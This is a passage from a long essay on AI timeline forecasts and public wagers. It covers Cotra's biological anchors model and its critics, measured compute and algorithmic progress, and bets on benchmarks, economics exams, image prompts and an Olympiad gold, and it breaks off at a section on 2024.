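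In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040 and put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In her ranking, the most important change was to what a transformative model must be able to do. She had assumed that it would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, particularly in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon produce the rest. She also thought that coding and similar work needed only short horizons, which pointed to the anchors that require less computing power.

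One result from 2022 pushed Cotra toward a later date. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's size, and she had assumed a slower increase. She had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so a rule that called for more data increased the computation needed to train it. A reader objected that a more efficient training method should make the date earlier. That would have been the result if she had fixed the required performance instead.

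Readers also noticed that her yearly probability dropped sharply after 2040. Her cumulative probability rose by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040, but by only 10 in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending could rise quickly because it was still low, and that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars and would find it hard to keep increasing that amount as quickly. Anyone who ties progress closely to compute should expect a similar drop, and should think AGI less likely in each coming year if the spending boom ends without it.

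### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long reply to Cotra in late 2021, written as a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec in 1988 and with an imaginary Open Philanthropy in 2020. He held that the arrival of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He argued that anyone can graph the available compute, but nobody knows how to graph researchers' knowledge, and the compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge is almost completely unknown. A careful estimate of available compute therefore doesn't produce a date.

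He thought the brain was a poor guide to the third because a machine may use compute very differently. By the same reasoning, a forecaster could expect the first AGI to use 20 watts because the brain runs on about that much. Averaging several such comparisons and adding wide margins would not help if none of them were related to the method that eventually works.

Yudkowsky's historical example was the Netflix Prize, a contest begun in 2006 to predict film ratings. A leading entry in 2007 combined 107 separate models because researchers had no standard way to get better results by putting much more compute into one model. Deep learning soon provided such a method. He argued that three decades was plenty of time for another change of that size, and that researchers looking for a method that needed less compute would probably find one well before 2050.

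He also tested against the past Cotra's assumption that algorithms improve only twofold every two or three years. It implies that a developer using pre-2017 techniques could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about twice the compute. It also implies that a team using 2006 Go methods could have reached professional strength with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He found both implications implausible.

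Finally, he pointed to "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 did.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said the report did not assume that AGI would come from the methods of 2020. Cotra had calculated when one expensive route would become affordable, and someone might find a cheaper route first, so her date was a loose upper limit. She expected the model to overestimate the probability for the next few years, because a lack of data or slow regulatory approval could slow developers, and to underestimate it by 2075, because researchers would probably have found another path by then. Karnofsky had made the same argument on his blog in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*,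 where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report.

The upper limit holds only if the expensive route works, and this was the real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Yudkowsky suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would probably lead to transformative AI. Neither could prove his view in 2021. Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would arrive soon. Deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier approaches had been replaced more often because they were making less progress.

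Karnofsky was less impressed by Platt's law. His own median was about 40 years away, and several people who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less. If AGI arrived around mid-century, "a few decades away" would have been a reasonable forecast for most of the past half-century.

A more recent criticism strengthens Yudkowsky's case. Cotra estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), noted that she based this partly on comparing artificial kidneys with real ones and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained very little information about how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

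The best case for Cotra's framework appears in a comment under her original post. A forecaster who thinks that data is the real bottleneck can enter a much larger requirement and a slower rate of improvement. On this view the report works like a climate model, and people who disagree about AI can use it to find out which input they disagree about. Checking which inputs turned out wrong would therefore be a fair test of the framework.

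### What happened to the inputs

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with actual growth in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post draws on John Crox's review of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's approach to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year in the period to 2025, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold algorithmic progress. The forecasts had put algorithmic progress at 1.3-fold, which implies about 2.8-fold for physical compute.

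The following table applies these figures to the ten-order gap.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6× | 18 |
| Physical compute as measured, algorithms as forecast | 4.7× | 15 |
| Physical compute as forecast, algorithms as measured | 8.3× | 11 |
| Both as measured | 10.7× | 10 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030. The original error may have been larger than the table shows, because Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 amount to only 2.5-fold growth.

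Alexander credits Cotra with roughly predicting the huge increase in data-centre spending when many people doubted that investors would pay for it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader who had thought in 2020 that debt markets would never fund construction on this scale conceded that she had been right. Her forecast of physical compute was too low, partly because she left out the length of training runs, and developers started to use their chips for longer on each leading model.

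Cotra said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal that nobody has yet reached. If she had kept the 16 months, the wait in the table's first row would have fallen from 18 years to 15. The remaining error came from the study, which measured progress on a task that was already easy. Later research found much faster progress at the frontier.

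The blogger Nostalgebraist had mentioned this weakness at the time, but only in passing. He mainly objected that the report depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed and that she should have used a range of rates instead of a single one. A range would have put more probability on early dates because it would have allowed for faster improvement than her single rate did.

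Other critics thought the error was not an accident. One commenter on Alexander's post suggested that social pressure had largely determined the conclusion in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because the study she used was practically the only one available. The commenter answered that her 2022 update shortened the timeline through about five changes, none of which simply raised the algorithmic rate, so a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020. According to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, by someone who reports knowing more about Open Philanthropy's views than was public, Cotra's was the only one of the organization's reports on the subject with a median about 30 years away. One gave a much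 later date and another a much earlier one, which is some evidence against the suggestion of social pressure.

A milder version of the criticism seems right. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor, raised the genome anchor, slowed the algorithmic trend and reserved weight only for the anchors being too low. Each choice had a reason, but each made the date later, and together they add up even if each is small. Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to adjust conservatively because they felt that a claim as large as theirs carried a burden of proof.

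*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) concludes that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, but it is too early to score either of them on the date. Cotra gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and nobody yet knows whether it will arrive by then. She has since abandoned her 2050 median, but that does not prove the original forecast wrong. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives no probabilities by year, so his forecast cannot be scored against hers. Karnofsky inferred from it a median between 2025 and 2040, which is much closer to current forecasts than 2050 is.

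### Compute and algorithms together

The table above treats physical compute and algorithmic progress as two independent inputs. This works only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

The gain from a new algorithm can be expressed as a function, *f*(*C*), where *C* is the compute used to train the old algorithm. The new one reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). If *f* is a constant, such as 3, the new algorithm multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor. If *f* rises with *C*, developers with more compute gain a larger factor.

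The team started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed its modern components one at a time. Most components had each saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before transformers arrived in 2017, the full set of improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving at small scale, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the team could not reach a hundredfold saving. Using data from hundreds of published models, Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

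Most of the missing gain appeared when the team increased the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a lenient performance threshold to 29-fold at a stricter one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The DeepMind finding about data that had affected Cotra's 2022 update added another 3.7-fold. The team's total for the period was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and the transformer and the data finding together made up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At a scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the decade could have been as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give.

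This supports Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-2. A developer limited to pre-2017 methods would have needed far more than twice the compute.

It also casts doubt on the idea of a single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of a network at a time. The models' algorithmic gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when the same models are measured against an ordinary transformer.

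The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest networks in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and they are sensitive to how well the team tuned the LSTMs. The analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that followed, which Epoch AI researchers have estimated to be equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) studied the question using published models. It compared how much less compute a given ability needs over time with how much more ability a given amount of compute produces, but its data did not cover a wide enough range of training runs to show whether progress depends on scale.

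The dependence on scale also affects how people discover improvements. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published the first widely used recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. They got it wrong, partly because their test models were too small, and the error made little difference at that scale. It wasted a lot of compute only when developers trained much larger models, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with larger experiments. Researchers with little compute might have discarded a good idea because its advantage did not yet show at the scale they could test.

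This matters most for timelines if growth in compute slows. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the ten-order-of-magnitude gap closes in about 10 years. Suppose instead that power shortages or export controls halve the growth of physical compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, the gap takes 13 years to close. If algorithmic progress depends on compute and slows in the same proportion, it takes 19. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every past measurement and still differ by six years.

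### How much the two priors explain

Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern in which people who trust compute forecast early dates and people who expect new ideas forecast late ones. Cotra and Yudkowsky reversed this pattern in 2021. Cotra relied on compute and gave the later date, while Yudkowsky gave the earlier one because he expected new ideas and thought they would reduce the compute required.

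People who shared Cotra's framework also disagreed widely. Karnofsky's median was around 2060, Cotra's was 2050, and some readers of the same report had medians before 2037. This range is wider than the gap between Cotra and Yudkowsky. Much of it came from differences in what each forecaster chose to predict, how far they adjusted for the burden of proof, and how fast they thought algorithms were improving. Cotra revised her forecast by ten years in 2022 mainly because she changed what she was predicting, and she did not change her mind about the importance of compute.

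The two priors explain the argument about method much better. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether anyone could date an invention by extending existing trends, and whether scaling up current systems would ever be enough. Alexander thinks the evidence since then favours Cotra, because the scaling laws have mostly held and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. His critic replies that reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more compute while they work on a problem, are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. On the tenfold estimate, reasoning models added the equivalent of about one year of growth at the measured rate, which is useful but small compared with a gap of ten or eleven orders of magnitude.

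Neither side had said beforehand what would count as a new idea, so they could not have settled a bet on it. The transformer shows why defining one would be hard. It was a new idea, and in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis it accounts for 72% of the algorithmic gains up to 2023, but most of its advantage appeared only after developers had increased their compute by several orders of magnitude.

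## 2022 to 2025: wagers on benchmarks, exams and images

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who doubted that AGI was close, specified in advance which results would count against them. They were responding to a post on the forum LessWrong by an author who saw a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of ability within three to seven years. Their reply, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered up to $1,000 at even odds that AI would pass no more than one of seven milestones by 1 January 2026. They offered the same bet for 2030 at 3 to 1 in their favour.

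### Seven milestones

| Milestone | What would count | Barnett's opinion some months later |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Above 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam | Scores were heading past 90% within a few years, and guessing alone earns 25% |
| Training run | More than 10³⁰ FLOP, or $1 billion at cloud prices, for one model | Compute was doubling every six months, which would be enough |
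| Mathematics | Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Programming | Above 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with one program per problem | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| Olympiad | A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
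| Dishes | A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, taking less than 120% of a person's time | Still thought he was right |
| Driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. At 3 to 1, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even, and Barnett wrote at the time that he would more likely than not lose it. He took the bet because he thought the odds were good, so it was not a forecast that AI would stall until 2030.

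Several readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post it answered, since a person who sees a 30% chance of imminent danger can consistently decline an even bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. Others thought that even odds of reaching such milestones by 2026 already amounted to a short timeline. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between an AI that does well on benchmarks and one that reshapes the economy.

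The bet was also less favourable to the sceptics than the odds on each milestone suggest. If each of the seven had an independent 25% chance of arriving in time, the chance of at least two would be about 56%, so someone who thought every milestone unlikely should still have refused to bet against them at even odds. Milestones that depend on the same general progress tend to arrive together or not at all, which helps the sceptics. If all seven did so, the chance of at least two would be only 25%.

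### Two early concessions

In mid-2022 Google published results for Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, which solved more than half of the MATH problems. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them. He had relied on other people's descriptions, including those of the researchers who compiled the set, and he found that many of the problems were simple enough for an ordinary calculation program. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but said this was because the problems were easy, not because language models were good at mathematics.

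One opponent answered that, in that case, models must already have had much of this skill when the bet began, and invited Barnett to replace MATH with something closer to what he had thought MATH measured. Barnett knew of no other good set of problems and declined. By November he expected to lose. In December he posted *Updating my AI timelines*, announcing that he had moved substantially towards shorter timelines.

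GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and averaged above 80% on MMLU. The terms required that score in every subject, though, and Barnett doubted the model had achieved it. People were already telling him he had lost. One cited the British government's plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, although the terms concerned the cost of a single training run. Barnett wrote that he did not look forward to years of such claims. On 16 March he conceded both bets and paid. Besiroglu, who later took the optimistic side of a wager on mathematics papers, conceded on 23 December 2023 and also paid. Helm-Burger accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out slower than he feared.

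Neither man had clearly lost under the terms when he conceded, but a tally of settled bets would show two defeats for sceptics, one of them nearly seven years before its deadline. This is an extreme case of early-settlement bias, though here the concessions were not misleading. In February 2025 Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version. AI passed the remaining mathematical milestone later that year, when two companies' systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

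Barnett admitted in a comment on the Manifold market that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and had not realised he would lose if existing trends merely continued. The training-run milestone is the clearest example. Compute for the largest runs was doubling every six months, so he could have calculated in April 2022 that three and a half years would bring seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. At constant prices, a developer who spent $8 million on a run at the start would spend about $1 billion at the end.

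He may have been too hard on himself about MMLU. A reader pointed out that the average person scores only about 35% on it and that GPT-3 scored about 45%, so 80% was still a demanding target. But the trend was visible on MMLU too.

Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken such a good bet. One reader suspected that people with short timelines were less confident in them than they sounded. Barnett thought hardly anyone had looked at the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak they were. The terms were probably also unattractive to the people he wanted to reach. Someone certain of winning the 2030 version would earn 33% over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, and someone who expected a catastrophe before then would have little use for the winnings.

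The two physical milestones were still unmet in 2025, and no published result seems clearly to have met either since. A video of a robot putting dishes away counts only if it comes with a failure rate below 1% and enough information to time the work. For the car, Tesla itself would have to publish error rates for normal weather and roads, including the mistakes a human driver prevented. A robot or car might therefore reach the required standard without anyone being able to show it under the terms. One reader who worked with robots thought the hardware would be too slow to meet the requirement until after 2030, and Barnett still expected to be right about dishes after he had given up on the rest.

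### The economics midterms

By the time Barnett conceded, he had taken the optimistic side of another wager, against Bryan Caplan. Caplan was the economist who had written about people who claim certainty but refuse to bet at long odds. In January 2023 he published *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Alex Tabarrok, his colleague at George Mason University, had assured him that AI could already outperform most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics exam, expecting a C−, the mark he gives students who repeat slogans without much comprehension.

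ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100. One question concerned a government that starts licensing car mechanics without raising the quality of their work. ChatGPT got no marks because it missed that licensing reduces the supply of mechanics, which raises their wages. On another question it confused absolute advantage, being better at something, with comparative advantage, giving up less to do it. Caplan concluded that it did a fine job of imitating a very weak student, and that enthusiasts were probably showing off only its best output.

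Barnett was struck by how little the D impressed him. As he recalled in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, AI ten years earlier could seldom give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He offered a bet, and Caplan's *AI Bet!* (2023) sets out the terms:

- By 30 January 2029 an AI that Barnett chooses must earn at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each.
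- Caplan marks the papers on the scale he uses for his students.
- The loser owes $500. Barnett paid his stake in January 2023, and the two men had adjusted the terms for expected inflation.
- Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may discard an unfair exam and substitute the one before it. If he discards more than four, the bet is off.

Caplan took his side of the bet because he thought new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception. He had done well with this rule. He told The Guardian, in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), that he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. A reader objected that someone who always says no will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

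Some believers in AI expected Caplan to win anyway. A reader of his blog, Bet On It, doubted that even Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, would get A's on five of six exams without knowing what the teacher had stressed in class.

GPT-4 took the exam two months after the bet began. Barnett marked its answers, trying to be as severe as Caplan, and gave it 66. Caplan marked a separate attempt and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Both scores are A's on Caplan's scale, where an A starts at 60. Their marks for individual questions differed considerably. On the minimum wage question, Barnett gave 8 out of 20 and Caplan gave 17, partly because the model had written different answers. A score near the A boundary could therefore easily fall on either side of it.

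In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted. He still hoped that GPT-4 had done well only because its training data included his earlier post, which contained the model answers, so he tried an exam for a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he reported that the model scored 74 out of 90, higher than any of his students.

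Caplan did not concede. He gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning through luck, and noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (March 2024) still recorded that he had never lost a public bet, and in February 2025 forecasters on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning. Barnett had conceded two bets he had not formally lost, while Caplan kept one open that he expected to lose. Both choices were within the rules, but a list of settled bets would make Barnett look like the worse forecaster.

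Caplan changed his mind about the software much more than about the economy. He told The Guardian that the economic effects could be ten times what he had expected and still not be huge, because he had expected so little. He also noted that the telephone took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe. He later bet against extreme changes in world output (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

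### Five pictures

Scott Alexander's wager was smaller and ran its full length. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, appeared in 2022 and produced attractive pictures but ignored the grammar of requests. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter named Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that language models had none either. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, and reminded Alexander of his naive expectation two years earlier that models would have 100 trillion parameters by about then.

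Alexander and his opponent bet $100 at even odds. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures got every detail right. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge any disagreement. Because some models refused to draw people, the pictures could show robots instead.

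Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows the prompts through four generations of models.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
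| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alexander declared victory in September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, because he thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. His readers protested, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to evaluate AI output, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the llama's bell looked more like a globe, the farmer hardly looked like a farmer, and the ball was closer to orange than red. Alexander then agreed to wait before claiming victory.

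Chen's team graded again in January 2024 to settle a forecasting question on whether any model had met the terms by the end of 2023. Prediction market traders had put the probability at 62%. Chen passed two of the five scenes, and some traders were furious. Alexander did the grading in the December 2024 column himself because he could no longer reach Chen, and he let the bet run on rather than claim a win. GPT-4o then got all five scenes right on 1 June 2025. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and was willing to count the ball as red, since the whole picture had a yellow tint.

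Alexander won the bet, but he had originally expected the problem to go away within months, and it took at least two and a half years. This error did not count against him because the bet had a three-year deadline. If he had put a probability on each year, as Lehmann recommends, his forecast would have scored well for 2025 and poorly for 2022.

The terms were also lenient about reliability. If attempts are independent, a model that draws each scene correctly only 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 94% chance of satisfying the terms. The 2024 models may have been about this reliable, and Alexander thought in hindsight that the judges had been right to dismiss models that sometimes succeeded by coincidence. GPT-4o produced its pictures on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than he needed to win.

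Alexander argued from this that there is no fundamental line between matching patterns and understanding, and that people call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as the ones humans can match. He conceded that GPT-4o still could not correctly draw a more complex scene: a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he could not prove the comparison.

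Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of large language models, objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had won a bet against an unknown commenter and written as though he had answered Marcus. Marcus had proposed a different test in 2014, which required a program to watch any television show or video and answer questions about it, and he said none had passed. He thought AI had only partly met his harder image challenges. He also argued that well-known examples are poor tests of broad ability because developers can train on them.

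Other readers tried to check this last point by changing the examples. One asked ChatGPT for altered versions of two pictures Marcus had complained about in 2022, an arrangement of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, and got both. But it made many errors when asked for a woman writing with her left hand while her watch showed 3:20, and it tended to draw every watch at 10:10. When the reader asked for computer code to draw the watch instead, the hands were still wrong, but the accompanying text showed that the code was meant to show the right time. The reader took this as a failure of drawing rather than comprehension, much as many people who know what a bicycle is cannot draw one that would work.

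### What passing a test shows

In each of these wagers, a sceptic treated a test as a measure of some deeper ability, and AI passed the test while people were still arguing about the ability. But Barnett did not link the test to the ability in the same way as Caplan and Vitor.

Barnett thought that his milestones would be trivial for AGI and very easy for AI only a few steps short of it. On that view, failure on the milestones is strong evidence that AGI is far away, but success is much weaker evidence that it is near, because weaker systems may succeed too. Losing the bet therefore did not oblige him to accept the hypothesis he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, although a reader told him it did after he conceded. Suppose a person who bets against the milestones gives short timelines a 20% probability, and thinks the milestones have a 95% chance of being met if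 short timelines are true and a 40% chance otherwise. That person has a 51% chance of losing, about what even odds imply, and losing should raise their probability of short timelines from 20% to 37%.

Barnett's own revision was larger. He said his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. He still gave some probability to much later dates because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the transformation.

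Caplan and Vitor believed that AI could not pass their tests without the deeper ability. Managerial Econ's *How will AI change Education and Computer Science?* (2023) quotes Caplan still describing his exams in May 2023 as "tough tests of deep understanding". If that description is right, GPT-4 has a deep understanding of economics, and Caplan more or less accepted this. Many of his readers instead rejected the description.

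There was some evidence that GPT-4 relied on memory. It got full marks on both questions that asked what a named author had argued, where a model's large memory gives it an advantage over a student. One reader of Bet On It replaced those marks with the average of the other true-or-false questions, and the total fell from 73 to 63.5, still an A, but closer to the cutoff. Another quoted a test on programming-contest problems from 2021, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September but none published after 12 September, which suggests it had memorized the earlier ones. Readers also complained that the new exam partly asked what Caplan thought, which made it a test of reading.

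Results on other exams varied too. On 4 April 2023, the day after Caplan posted about his new exam, *ChatGPT fails economics* on the blog The Big Questions described an exam on which the model did worse than the blogger had expected. Commenters recommended GPT-4, which had solved a game theory problem that ChatGPT could not.

Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also did the arithmetic in a new cost-benefit question perfectly, and GPT-4o drew the altered blocks and the horse. The evidence on MATH is also mixed. In 2024 a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's post linked to a paper as evidence that the problems were in the models' training data. Others replied that changing the numbers in a problem often makes it harder for people too, and that tests on a carefully matched new set of school arithmetic problems had shown some developers' models relying on memorization, but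 hardly any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Sceptics who reply that a test did not measure understanding also weaken their own earlier case, because they had cited models' failures on such tests as proof that the models did not understand. If a system can pass Caplan's exam without understanding economics, then ChatGPT's D was poor evidence that it lacked understanding, and the same goes for DALL-E 2's misplaced lipstick. A sceptic who thought all along that a model could pass without understanding should have given it a good chance of passing, and would then have refused these bets at even odds.

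The two milestones that went unmet longest are the only ones on Barnett's list that require a machine to act in the physical world. Under Caplan's post on the GPT-4 result, one reader warned that people had been just as confident about self-driving cars in 2016. Another answered that nobody outside the companies had a benchmark for cars then, so there was no public trend to extend, while language models have many benchmarks and their scores have risen smoothly. If this is right, the mistake Barnett described, ignoring the trend, applies to the exams and the training run but not to the robot or the car, for which he had no comparable trend to consult.

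## 2022 to 2025: the Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

An Olympiad gold medal was one of Barnett's seven milestones, and two better-known forecasters had estimated its probability before he published his list. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, four and a half hours each day, and experts mark each written proof out of seven. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. That usually takes five complete solutions, though four were enough in three of the ten contests up to 2024.

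Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the question online in November 2021, and Christiano wrote up the terms of their bet the following February. They staked their reputations but no money.

### How a dispute about the future became one about mathematics

Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly in fields where many well-funded teams compete, so he expected very fast economic growth before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought a trend might hold or break, and that people only learn afterwards which graph was the right one to extend. Christiano was tired of both sides reading the same events as support for their own view, and he pressed Yudkowsky to make predictions on the record.

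The central disagreement was hard to bet on. Yudkowsky named outcomes that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano offered a bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected only once catastrophe was close, and Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying. They settled on theorem-proving because Yudkowsky was more hopeful about it.

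Christiano first thought an AI was significantly more than five years away from winning Olympiad gold. He put the chance at about 1% for 2024, and then at less than 4% by the end of 2025. He raised that figure to 8% after reading ten years of past papers and noticing how often four solutions had been enough for gold, but he kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8% to a stricter version that required an open-source system, with a median date of 2039.

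The AI had to exist before the contest it attempted and work within the contestants' time limits. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would win nothing if the AI earned a silver or bronze, an outcome to which Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to overwhelmingly powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. If he gave a gold an 8% chance, these figures imply that no gold by 2025 should have lowered the first probability only to about 23.7% and the second to about 28.3%.

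### What each forecast earned

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in scored tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025. Participating experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold by 2025, and the table scores all four forecasts against that outcome. Comparing the scores assumes that the forecasters answered similar enough questions.

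| Forecaster | Probability of a gold | Brier score | Bits behind Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | – |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 2.8 |

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits over Yudkowsky, so he would have needed seven or eight such results to make up for one loss. This is fair because he was claiming that an unlikely event was even less likely than Yudkowsky thought, and if the event didn't happen, that would be only weak evidence for his lower probability.

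Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of the four, but he too thought a gold unlikely, and his Brier score is much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. Others did better. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet against Michael Vassar at even odds, which implies that the bettor put the probability at 50% or higher.

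### Silver in 2024

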